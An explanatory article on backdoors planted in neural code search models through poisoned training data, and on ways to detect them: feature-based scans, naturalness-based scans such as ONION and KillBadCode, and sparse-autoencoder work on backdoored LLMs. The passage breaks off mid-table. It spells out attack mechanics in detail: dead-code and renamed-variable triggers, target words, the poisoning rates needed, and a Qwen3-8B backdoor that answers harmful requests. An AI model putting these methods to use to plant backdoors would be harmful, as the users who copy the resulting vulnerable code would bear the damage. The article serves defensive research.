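# Detecting Poisoned Training Data by Testing Whether a Model's Output Still Follows the Query

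## How poisoned training data plants a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a machine-learning model learns in training and that changes its output when a particular pattern, called the trigger, is present. An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. On inputs without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary quality tests rarely reveal the backdoor. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first such attack to 2017, against image classifiers, and describes later ones on audio, text and malware detection.

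Researchers extended backdoor attacks to code search in 2022. In code search, a programmer describes a task in plain English, and a model returns existing functions that carry it out. These models learn from public repositories, where anyone can post code. Programmers may copy the top result straight into a product, so an attacker who can make the model rank a flawed function higher can get that flaw into other people's software.

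There are three approaches to finding this kind of poisoning. Some researchers search the model's internal vectors for traces of the poisoned examples, and others look for words or code that seem out of place. A third group changes part of the input and checks whether the output still follows the input's meaning. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for code search. Readers need some idea of what poisoning does to a model to judge any of these approaches.

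### How a search model ranks code

Early code search matched keywords, but a neural code search model is designed to compare meanings. Its query encoder turns the query into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a second encoder does the same for every code snippet. The model scores each snippet by the similarity of the two vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It then ranks the snippets from highest to lowest score. In the example from GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing*, a search for "user authentication" can find code that mentions only "login validation". AI agents now use this kind of search as well as programmers. The coding company Cursor trained its own embedding model so that its AI agent can look up code this way, as Heule, Jia and Jain explain in *Improving agent with semantic search*.

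The encoders learn from pairs, each consisting of a function and the comment that describes it. The comment stands in for a query. Training takes the pairs in batches. For each query, the function that belongs to it counts as the right answer and all the other functions in the batch count as wrong ones. The training set-up in *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, is typical. For a query *q<sub>i</sub>* with matching snippet *c<sub>i</sub>* in a batch of *N* pairs, training minimises

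$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i, c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(q_i, c_j)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two vectors and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from the right answer. The loss is small when the matching snippet accounts for nearly all of the sum below the line. In effect, training pulls matching pairs together and pushes everything else apart.

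Any feature that helps pick the right snippet out of the batch lowers the loss in this formula, whether or not the feature relates to meaning. In clean data, the useful features are mostly the ones a reader would want the model to use, such as the operations and names that a function shares with its description. Poisoning adds another feature that helps the model pick the right snippet.

### A second association

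An attacker chooses a common query word, such as "file", as the target word. In the poisoned training pairs, every description that contains "file" is paired with a function that has the same small addition, the trigger, which doesn't change the function's behaviour. The trigger therefore marks the right answer for queries containing "file", and the encoders can lower the loss by moving the word and the trigger closer together. When a query doesn't contain the word, a function with the trigger is a wrong answer, so training pushes it away from the query.

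The model still learns what functions do, but it also learns the backdoor, and the two compete whenever a query contains the target word. The invented scores below are for a correct function that reads a file and closes it, and a flawed one that leaves it open.

| Snippet | Clean model, "read a file into a string" | Poisoned model, same query | Poisoned model, "read a document into a string" |
|---|---|---|---|
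| Correct function | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Flawed function | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Flawed function with trigger | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

In the clean model, the trigger adds nothing to the flawed function's score, and the flawed function ranks below the correct one. In the poisoned model, the correct function scores 0.07 higher on meaning than the flawed function does without the trigger, but the trigger adds 0.16 to the flawed function's score, which puts it first. Replacing "file" with "document" removes this increase.

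The flawed code, or bait, causes the harm, but it need not appear in the training data. In both attacks described below, the poisoned training pairs contain sound code plus a trigger, and the attacker combines the trigger with the bait only in the snippets that the finished model will search. A scan of the training data for security holes could therefore find none.

The word "target" causes some confusion in this literature because it can refer to a model's input or its output. In code search, it means the target word, an ordinary word that innocent users type in their queries. In work on classifiers, it usually means the target output, the class that the attacker wants the model to give.

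The two kinds of attack also differ in mechanism. In BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class, whatever else the image showed. The patch alone was enough to trigger the backdoor, and whoever presented the image controlled it. A code search backdoor needs both a target word in the query and a trigger in the snippet, and these come from different people. Chen and colleagues point out that users set it off without knowing. Attackers therefore prefer frequent words, because a backdoor tied to a rare one would hardly ever fire.

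### Dead code and renamed variables

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate the attack on code search, in *You See What I Want You to See*. They used the 457,461 Python pairs of functions and descriptions in CodeSearchNet, a public collection. Their trigger was a logging statement inside a loop set to repeat zero times. This is dead code, which does nothing when the program runs. In the main experiment, they put the trigger into every training function whose description contained "file", about 6.2% of the corpus.

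To measure the effect they took snippets from around the middle of the results, added the trigger, and recorded where each one landed. Their measure, the average normalized rank, divides the snippet's position by the length of the whole list and averages over queries:

$$\mathrm{ANR} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{\mathrm{rank}(q, c')}{|C|} \times 100\%$$

*Q* is the set of queries, *c′* is the snippet with the trigger, and |*C*| is the number of snippets in the list. A low value means a successful attack. The team also counted how many triggered snippets reached the top five. They tracked general search quality with the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of one divided by the position of the correct answer. A score of 1 is perfect.

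| Model | ANR before | ANR after | Triggered snippets in top five, after | Mean reciprocal rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiRNN (an older recurrent network) | 50.37% | 4.43% | 72.96% | 0.1906, 0.1640 |
| Transformer | 48.86% | 7.91% | 5.21% | 0.5783, 0.5766 |
| CodeBERT (pre-trained on code) | 43.81% | 29.07% | 0.00% | 0.9292, 0.9177 |

The headline result, a rise in average normalized rank from 50% to 4.43%, comes from the recurrent network, the model least likely to be deployed. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.19, so it was a poor search engine even before the attack. On CodeBERT, the best of the three models, the triggered snippets moved up but none reached the top five. The average normalized rank can also make an attack look more effective than it is. The Transformer's average of 7.91% sounds close to the top, but in a list of a thousand snippets it is about 79th place,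 and few users will scroll that far.

For queries without the word "file", the triggered snippets in the recurrent network fell from 47.85% to 82.68% of the way down the ranking, as one would expect if training had pushed the trigger away from every other word.

Wan and colleagues attribute CodeBERT's resistance to its pre-training on a large amount of code. *BadCS* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason that fits the competition described above: a model that is learning the ordinary overlap between queries and code may ignore the link between keyword and trigger. If a model can already pick out the right function by what it does, the trigger adds little useful information.

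A year later, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced BadCode, a more effective attack that makes a smaller change, in *Backdooring Neural Code Search*. BadCode adds a short fragment to the name of a function or variable. Programmers often extend names this way, so the fragment is less noticeable than a pointless loop. BadCode also uses a different fragment for each target word, which makes the association easier for the model to learn. Across three target words and two pre-trained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, it lowered the average normalized rank from 47.36% to 11.13%. The dead-code trigger lowered it only to 27.72% on the same models.

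Even so, only 1.58% of BadCode's snippets climbed from the middle of the list into the top five. But a real attacker would start higher, with a function that does nearly what the user asked for and so already ranks well. Sun and colleagues also tested this case, using snippets that began in 11th place. BadCode brought 78.75% of them into the top ten and 40.06% into the top five, compared with 64.90% and 20.75% for dead code. The top-five figures are more informative, because a snippet in 11th place needs to gain only one position to enter the top ten. In one example, the query was about checking whether a web address is valid, and a function from a real library moved from 13th place to first. That function has a known flaw that exposes applications to denial-of-service attacks.

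Both attacks needed a lot of poisoned data. Wan and colleagues used between 10,000 and 26,000 poisoned pairs. When Sun and colleagues poisoned only a quarter of the "file" pairs, 1.6% of the corpus, BadCode's average normalized rank on CodeBERT was 31.61%, compared with 10.42% when they poisoned all of them. Getting that much code into someone else's training set is hard, but Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, have since made attacks on code models work at much lower poisoning rates. The evidence for code search is still experimental. The real poisoning incidents that NIST lists involve a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, all of which kept learning from new data after release.

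The damage can extend beyond the search results. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* that when a language model wrote programs with the help of a backdoored search model, its code was vulnerable in over 40% of the targeted scenarios.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Sun and colleagues tested whether people could spot poisoned code by reading it. They recruited six computer science undergraduates and split them into two groups of three. Beforehand, one group learned about backdoors in image models and the other about backdoors in text models, but neither learned about triggers in code search. For each attack, the students read 100 snippets, 25 of which contained a trigger, and each group decided by majority vote which snippets were poisoned.

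The first group's scores on BadCode, in the version that uses one fixed fragment per target word, correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged as poisoned | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trigger | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| Clean | 11 | 64 | 75 |

Four measures follow from such a table, and work on detection relies on them throughout.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 8 of 19, or 42%.
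- Recall is the share of poisoned items that the detector catches: 8 of 25, or 32%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.36. It is low if either of them is low.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean items that the detector wrongly flags: 11 of 75, or about 15%.

F1 was between 0.35 and 0.46 across both groups and both versions of BadCode. For dead code, it was 0.87 in the group that knew about images and 0.98 in the group that knew about text. The panel had only six students, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance. The automatic detectors that both teams tried also did badly.

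Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here. The students judged 72 of every 100 snippets correctly, but someone who called every snippet clean would have judged 75 correctly. Precision can also mislead, because it depends on how common the poisoned snippets are. If one snippet in a hundred carried the trigger instead of one in four, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 2%.

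The effect of a false positive rate also depends on what the detector examines. The overview of defences in *DeBackdoor* (2025) separates those that examine training data, those that filter inputs while the model is running, and those that inspect the model itself. At a false positive rate of 15%, a developer using the first kind throws away 15% of the good training examples, which may be tolerable. The second kind flags roughly one harmless request in seven, and a company using the third rejects about one sound model in seven.

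Each kind of check also requires different access. Sorting training examples requires the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually does not have. A run-time check can work without that data, but it slows down every request, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, warn that it can flag inputs that are legitimate but unusual. In code search, a run-time check can flag either the query or one of the returned snippets. Chen and colleagues flag queries, while the detectors they compare theirs with flag snippets.

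A suspicious query may reveal that a model has a backdoor without identifying any of the training pairs that planted it. Tracing the misbehaviour back to those pairs is a separate task, which NIST calls poison forensics.

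## The case for inspecting a model's internal features

A trigger that changes a model's behavior must also change its internal features. In code search, the model scores a snippet only through its vector, so a trigger that raises the score must have changed the vector. Feature-based detection looks for these changes as clusters or outliers among the model's internal vectors.

Training should also make the mark large, because the trigger predicts the attacker's output almost perfectly in poisoned data, and a network amplifies whatever predicts well. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) concludes from this that, to stay hidden, an attacker would need data from which ordinary training never produces such a mark. An attacker who only contributes examples would have to achieve this without running the training.

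If the argument holds, a defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a set of examples known to be clean. The scan also returns a list of training examples to delete, unlike a test that flags suspicious queries.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, began with a simple observation. A poisoned model may label both a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit", but it does so for different reasons. In the first it recognises a speed limit sign, and in the second a stop sign plus the sticker. Their method looks for the two reasons in six steps:

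1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, meaning the outputs of its neurons.
3. Sort these records by class.
4. Compress each record to ten numbers with independent component analysis, because distances mean little when there are thousands of dimensions.
5. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
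6. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

K-means returns two clusters even for a clean class, so a further check must determine whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without the suspect cluster and let the new network classify it. The new network gives most genuine examples their existing label, but assigns poisoned ones to the class they came from. Comparing cluster sizes needs less computation. Clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 15/85. The silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data, was less useful because its ranges for clean and poisoned classes overlapped. One poisoned class scored 0.09 and some clean ones 0.11.

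On handwritten digits, with a tenth of each class poisoned, clustering the network's features separated poisoned from clean examples with an F1 of 99.96%. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 15.8%. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. The poisoned film reviews were positive reviews labelled as negative, with the signature "travelerthehorse" at the end as the trigger. The method isolated a cluster of 479 reviews, and the signature came first in a list of the cluster's main words, so a person could identify the trigger from the list.

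Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that this works because a poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign, and the network must still tell stop signs from speed limit signs to perform normally. This explanation assumes that the attacker mislabeled the example.

### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues replaced clustering with a search for outliers along a single direction. Take the *n* training examples of one class, and let *R(x<sub>i</sub>)* be the feature vector of example *x<sub>i</sub>* in one of the network's later layers. Subtract the class average $\hat{R}$ from each vector and stack the results as the rows of a matrix:

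$$M = \begin{bmatrix} R(x_1)-\hat{R} \\ \vdots \\ R(x_n)-\hat{R} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x_i)$$

The top right singular vector of *M*, written *v*, is the direction of length 1 along which these centred points spread out most. Each example's outlier score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\big)^2$$

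The defender sets ε to the largest share of poisoned examples they expect in a class, removes the 1.5ε*n* examples with the highest scores, and retrains the network from scratch.

Six invented points show the arithmetic. Four are clean and two are poisoned. The averages of the two coordinates are 3 and 2.

| Point | Features | Centred | Score | Score if the poisoned points start at 2.5 instead of 7 |
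|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | (0, 2) | (−3, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| B, clean | (1, 4) | (−2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| C, clean | (1, 0) | (−2, −2) | 4 | 4 |
| D, clean | (2, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| P, poisoned | (7, 3) | (4, 1) | 16 | 1 |
| Q, poisoned | (7, 1) | (4, −1) | 16 | 1 |

The squares of the centred first coordinates sum to 50, those of the second sum to 10, and the products of the two coordinates sum to zero. The direction of greatest spread is therefore the horizontal axis, *v* = (1, 0), and each point's score is the square of its centred first coordinate. With ε at one third, the rule removes 1.5 × 2 = 3 points: P, Q and the clean point A.

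Losing A is a predictable result of the rule, because at least a third of what it removes is clean even when the defender guesses ε exactly. It also removes the same share from classes that contain no poison.

The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images with a small coloured mark and a wrong label. In 14 of the 16 main runs, ten or fewer poisoned images remained after the removal step. After retraining, the backdoor worked about as rarely as in a network trained without poisoned images. In the worst run, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained. The backdoor in that run had worked on only 74% of test images before removal, so the network had learned the trigger weakly and its features showed less trace of it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*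 (2021) similarly reports that poisoned and clean vectors separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

### How far apart the groups must be

The last column of the table shows a case where the method fails. The poisoned points now start at 2.5, still to the right of every clean point, so a vertical line would separate the two groups. But the points spread more vertically than horizontally, so *v* turns to the vertical axis. The rule removes two clean points, B and C, and only one of the two poisoned points.

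Tran and colleagues proved a condition that rules this out. Let μ<sub>D</sub> and μ<sub>W</sub> be the average feature vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The method can separate the groups if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|_2^2 \ \geq\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Separation here means that some threshold exists along *v* such that less than a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a share ε of the poisoned ones fall short of it. The reason for the condition lies in how widely the mixed data spread along a direction *u* of length 1. Let Δ stand for μ<sub>D</sub> − μ<sub>W</sub>, and let *s<sub>D</sub>*² and *s<sub>W</sub>*² be the variances of the clean and the poisoned examples along *u*. The variance of the whole set along *u* is then

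$$\mathrm{Var}(u) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,(u\cdot\Delta)^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,s_D^2 + \varepsilon\,s_W^2$$

The last two terms are the ordinary variation within each group. The first is extra variance from the gap between the two averages. It is greatest along the line that joins them, and *v* points along that line only if this extra variance outweighs the ordinary variation. In the example, a gap of 6 between the averages adds 48 of the 50 units of horizontal spread. A gap of 1.5 adds only 3, for a total horizontal spread of 5, so *v* follows the larger vertical spread of 10 instead.

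The condition requires a wide gap between the averages, about 7.7σ at 10% poisoning, 11σ at 5%, and 24σ at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, and the team did not try to find the smallest constant, so the method can succeed with smaller gaps. Still, the formula shows a weak step in the argument for this approach, because the fact that a backdoor must be represented somewhere guarantees only that Δ is not zero. Detection needs Δ to be large compared with the other variation in the layer under inspection.

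In tests on images, the team merged cats and dogs into one class of "pets" to increase the ordinary variation, and the method still removed every poisoned car from it, but source code varies in many more ways than images do.

### Which features to scan in code models

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) applied the method to models that predict a function's name from its body. Neither the counts of words in the code nor the vectors that the model assigns to individual tokens separated poisoned from clean functions. They then tried two kinds of features from deeper in the network, the encoder output and the context vectors. The encoder output is a single vector for the whole function. The context vectors are weighted sums of the encoder's states, which the model recomputes for each word it outputs.

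They compared these in two models, seq2seq and code2seq. Seq2seq reads code as a sequence of tokens, while code2seq reads paths through the code's syntax tree. The results below are for Java, with one fixed piece of dead code as the trigger. Each cell gives the recall, followed by how often the backdoor still worked after retraining.

| Model and poisoning rate | Encoder output | Context vectors |
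|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, 1% | 99.6%, 0% | 0%, 99.9% |
| seq2seq, 5% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| code2seq, 1% | 0%, 92.2% | 64.5%, 88.6% |
| code2seq, 5% | 17.6%, 97.8% | 96.9%, 2.2% |

The features that worked better for one model worked worse for the other. In code2seq the encoder output is an average over many paths, which probably dilutes the trigger. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi could see which features worked because they had planted the poison themselves, but a defender with an unknown dataset can't check this way.

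They also changed the score. A piece of dead code alters a function in several ways at once, so its trace can spread over several directions. They therefore took the top *k* singular vectors, stacked them as the rows of a matrix *V*, and measured each example's distance from the average across all of them:

$$s(x_i) = \big\|(R(x_i)-\hat{R})\,V^{\top}\big\|_2$$

They settled on *k* = 10, which became the usual setting in later work on code models. High recall did not always disable the backdoor. When 5% of the training data was poisoned with randomly varied dead code, code2seq's context vectors exposed 96% of the poisoned functions, but roughly a thousand remained in the data and the backdoor still worked 31.6% of the time.

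### Retuning the method

Later studies of code models often reported that spectral signatures performed poorly. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, suspected that the method's settings were the cause. They poisoned models that write one-sentence summaries of Python functions, so that any function containing the trigger received a summary saying that it loads safely from disk. The triggers were fixed dead code, randomly generated ("grammatical") dead code, and the adaptive triggers of *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), which vary with the surrounding code. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

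The team tried seven values of *k* from 1 to 50, features from two models (CodeBERT and CodeT5), and removing either 10% or 15% of the data. Testing all 252 combinations of settings and attacks took 1,260 GPU hours. The table gives the attack's success rate after the defence, first with the usual setting and then with the best one.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
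| Fixed | 0%, 0% | 98.25%, 28.07% | 100%, 42.11% |
| Grammatical | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4.29% | 100%, 99.02% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 38.95%, 13.68% |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting is suboptimal in six of the nine cases, with an average loss of 41.67 percentage points. Judged by attack success rate alone, it is suboptimal in five, because both settings reduced the rate to zero in the other four. Some of the gains are very large, so earlier studies underrated the method. But the team found the best settings by measuring how often the attack still worked, which requires test examples containing the trigger, so the right-hand figures are what a defender could achieve with perfect tuning.

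The good results at 1% poisoning probably come from the amount of data removed, even though the separation condition implies that rare poison is harder to find. Every setting in the search discarded at least 10% of the data, so at 1% poisoning at least nine in ten of the discarded examples were clean. At 10% poisoning, a scan that removes a similar share of the data can miss very little of the poison. If it catches 90% of the poison and removes 15% of the data, about 1.2% of what remains is poisoned, and the attacks needed only 1%.

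This also explains why recall was a poor predictor of the defence's success. Their rank correlation was 0.31 overall and close to zero at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. Le and colleagues instead recommend the negative predictive value, the share of retained examples that are clean, which had a correlation of 0.76. Researchers who planted the poison can calculate it without retraining a model for every setting, but a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't calculate it.

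They also advise estimating the poisoning rate first and choosing *k* to suit. Heavy poisoning inflates a model's score on test data from the same source, so a result far above published ones is a warning sign. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the summaries' score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, rose from 17.69 to about 26. For low rates they recommend a *k* of 10 or more, and the evidence for this is clear. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average with such settings and 97.8% with smaller ones. For high rates they recommend a *k* of 3 or less, but the evidence is much weaker. The averages at 10% poisoning were 90.14% and 91.65%, a difference well within the margin of error.

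In a small test at 1% poisoning on a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, raising *k* from 10 to 50 halved the success rates of the adaptive trigger (from 25% to 12.5%) and the grammatical trigger (from 100% to 50%). The fixed trigger still worked every time.

### Features that different backdoors share

The best recent support for inspecting features comes from work on language models. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether backdoors with different triggers and purposes use the same internal mechanisms. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy, then ranked the features by how much their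 average activity differed between the two models.

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it print a menacing slogan. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors.

The team then adjusted these features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one of the five cut the success of two backdoors by 96% and 79%. The first falsified sentiment ratings, and the second gave dangerous advice to users in a certain country. Amplifying another feature produced the same two behaviours on 89% and 78% of prompts without a trigger. Blocking the shared features during fine-tuning also kept most backdoors from forming. These features therefore help cause the behaviour, which makes them stronger evidence than a cluster that only coincides with it. The effect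 was weaker for a backdoor inserted by editing the model's weights, where suppression cut success by at most 42%.

Detection worked less well. The team trained a classifier on the harmful-request backdoor and tested it unchanged on other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5. The classifier therefore did better than guessing, but not well enough for an alarm that has to run on every prompt.

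Mahmoud and colleagues thus support the claim that defenders can find a backdoor's representation in current models. They do not show that this representation can be used to trace the poisoned data, because their detector flags prompts, not training examples. Finding the features also required known triggers and a clean copy of the model. Their backdoors switch a chatbot from one kind of behaviour to another, whereas a code search backdoor only raises the score of certain snippets, so it may not use similar features.

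### When the backdoor is a match between query and code

Feature-based detection has so far failed in code search. In *You See What I Want You to See*, Wan and colleagues tried spectral signatures against their own dead-code attack and judged the defence not yet effective. Sun and colleagues tested both methods on 16 combinations of model, target word and trigger, covering BadCode and the dead-code attack.

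| Method | Poisoned snippets flagged | Clean snippets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 3.8% to 32.8% | 7.5% to 35.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 5.3% to 8.5% | 7.1% to 9.7% |

A detector that picked snippets at random would flag poisoned and clean ones at the same rate. Activation clustering did worse than random in all 16 tests. Spectral signatures did worse than random in 12, and in the other four their advantage was at most about one percentage point.

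One likely reason is that nothing in the poisoned data carries a wrong label. A poisoned function keeps its correct description, so it has no other class to resemble. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack on image models that also avoids wrong labels, as well as visible triggers in the training images. Out of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, spectral signatures flagged 135, and in most cases none of those were poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images.

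Code search also has no classes. Both methods process a classifier's data one class at a time, which limits ordinary variation. A search corpus is a single pool of functions of every kind, so σ² includes the variation across all of them. Le and colleagues found that ordinary properties of code interfered with the scan in their summarisation models. The poisoned functions that the scan missed tended to be longer than the ones it caught when it used CodeBERT's features, and shorter when it used CodeT5's.

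The most serious objection is that a scan of code vectors examines only the code, which contains the trigger, and not the queries, which contain the target word. The trigger moves a function's vector towards queries about files, where functions that handle files belong anyway. When the attacker poisons every "file" pair, as in the main experiments, the poisoned functions are the same as the functions described with that word, so even a perfect cluster would look like a topic.

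Scanning the query and code together might help. Sun and colleagues scanned only the features of snippets, so their results don't show whether it would. The name-prediction experiments are somewhat encouraging, because the context vectors that made detection work in code2seq depend on both the code and the word the model is about to output. CodeBERT could supply something similar, since its pre-training joined descriptions and code into one sequence.

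However, concatenating the query and code vectors would help little. If the poisoned pairs are equally far from the clean pairs in both vectors, the squared gap in the separation condition doubles. But training has made the vectors of matching pairs nearly alike, so their ordinary variation is strongly correlated and its variance nearly doubles too, which leaves the ratio that determines detection almost unchanged.

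A better candidate is to multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. For vectors of length 1, these products add up to the cosine similarity, so they show how much each coordinate contributes to a pair's score. A planted link would draw on the same few coordinates in thousands of pairs, but so would a legitimate one. Sun and colleagues listed the code tokens most often paired with "file". The top ten include "path" and "open", which a good search model should connect with the word. A scan of pairs could show that "file" has a strong link to some piece of code, but someone would still have to read the code, or change the query and see what happens to the ranking, to find out whether the link has anything to do with meaning.

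## The case for looking for unnatural text and code

An attacker adds a trigger to text or code that someone else wrote, and the addition often fits badly with its surroundings. Naturalness-based detection uses a language model to find words or code tokens that look out of place. It doesn't need the suspect model, so a developer can scan the data before training anything on it. In code search, where scans of internal features did no better than chance, one such method detected every poisoned example in its first tests.

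### Perplexity and the deletion test

A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one number for a text of *N* words:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words each time. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of perplexity, so both are higher for text that is harder to predict.

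Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used perplexity to find triggers in sentences. Their method deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity falls. If *p*<sub>0</sub> is the perplexity of the whole sentence and *p<sub>i</sub>* the perplexity without word *i*, the word's suspicion score is

$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

ONION removes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model. Qi and colleagues give the example "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is the trigger. The table below shows one divided by each word's probability, using invented values.

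| Deleted word | I | really | love | cf | this | 3D | movie | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 5 | 79 | |
| cf | 10 | 20 | 10 | – | 10 | 200 | 5 | 16 | 63 |
| really | 10 | – | 20 | 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 5 | 112 | −33 |
| 3D | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100,000 | 100 | – | 10 | 76 | 3 |

Deleting "cf" removes the least likely word and makes "this" easier to predict. Deleting "really" raises the perplexity, because "cf" then counts for more in a shorter sentence. The harmless word "3D" scores slightly above zero, so a threshold of zero would remove it too.

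With GPT-2 as the language model, ONION lowered the success rates of five attacks by an average of 56 percentage points and reduced the models' accuracy on clean text by about one point. It was less effective against whole-sentence triggers, which still worked 65% to 77% of the time on film reviews. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), two newer attacks on language models still succeeded at least 98% of the time on news articles after ONION's filtering.

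The scores of triggers and ordinary words also overlap. In one clean review "soccer" scored 86.90, while the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in a poisoned one. ONION removed at least one word from 29% of the clean reviews in that test. This does little harm when the model can still classify the review without the missing word, but a developer who discarded a training example after each of these mistakes would lose many clean examples.

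### Adding up the evidence across a dataset

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on BadCode, adapted the deletion test to code in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*. Their method, KillBadCode, relies on an older finding that programmers write repetitive code, much of which a simple statistical model can predict.

ONION worked badly on code. In one C function with a dead `if` statement as the trigger, every trigger token scored below zero, while the ordinary tokens "static" and "uint8_t" scored above zero. The trigger tokens probably scored low because deleting one token from a complete statement breaks it. On code search data, ONION flagged 77% to 81% of the clean snippets but only 35% to 49% of the poisoned ones.

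KillBadCode uses a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it. The model learns from a small set of clean code, and about 2,000 snippets are enough. For a snippet *s* of *n* tokens, the cross-entropy is

$$H(s) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i \mid t_{i-3}, t_{i-2}, t_{i-1})$$

KillBadCode deletes each token in turn and records the gain in naturalness, meaning the fall in cross-entropy. It ignores deletions that make the code less natural. It then adds up the gains for each distinct token *t* over the whole dataset *D*, where *s*<sub>−*i*</sub> is the snippet without its *i*-th token:

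$$G(t) = \sum_{s \in D}\ \sum_{i:\,t_i = t} \max\big(0,\ H(s) - H(s_{-i})\big)$$

KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as suspected triggers and deletes every training sample that contains one of them. It deletes the whole sample because in many attacks the label is false too.

Adding up the gains reduces false alarms because a trigger has to appear in many samples. Suppose an odd but harmless name gains 0.5 in each of 20 snippets, and a trigger gains only 0.05 in each of 2,500. The name's gain per snippet is ten times the trigger's, but its total is 10 and the trigger's is 125. Sun and colleagues observed the same reversal between the ordinary token "hex" and one of BadCode's fragments. However, KillBadCode always flags the ten top-ranked tokens, so it would delete samples even from an unpoisoned dataset.

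Larger language models did worse. On defect detection data poisoned with BadCode, the 4-gram model found all the poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 3.81% of the clean ones. CodeLlama also found all the poisoned samples but flagged 92.87% of the clean ones, and it took 21 hours, compared with 20 minutes for the 4-gram model. Sun and colleagues explain that a large model uses the whole snippet to make its predictions, so one strange token has little effect on them. The 4-gram model uses only the nearest tokens, and the trigger never appeared in its training data.

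### What KillBadCode found and what it discarded

Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training data for defect detection, clone detection (recognising functions that do the same thing), code search and bug repair, using five kinds of trigger. KillBadCode's recall was 100% in all 20 combinations of task and trigger, and the table gives its false positive rates.

| Trigger | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
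|---|---|---|---|---|
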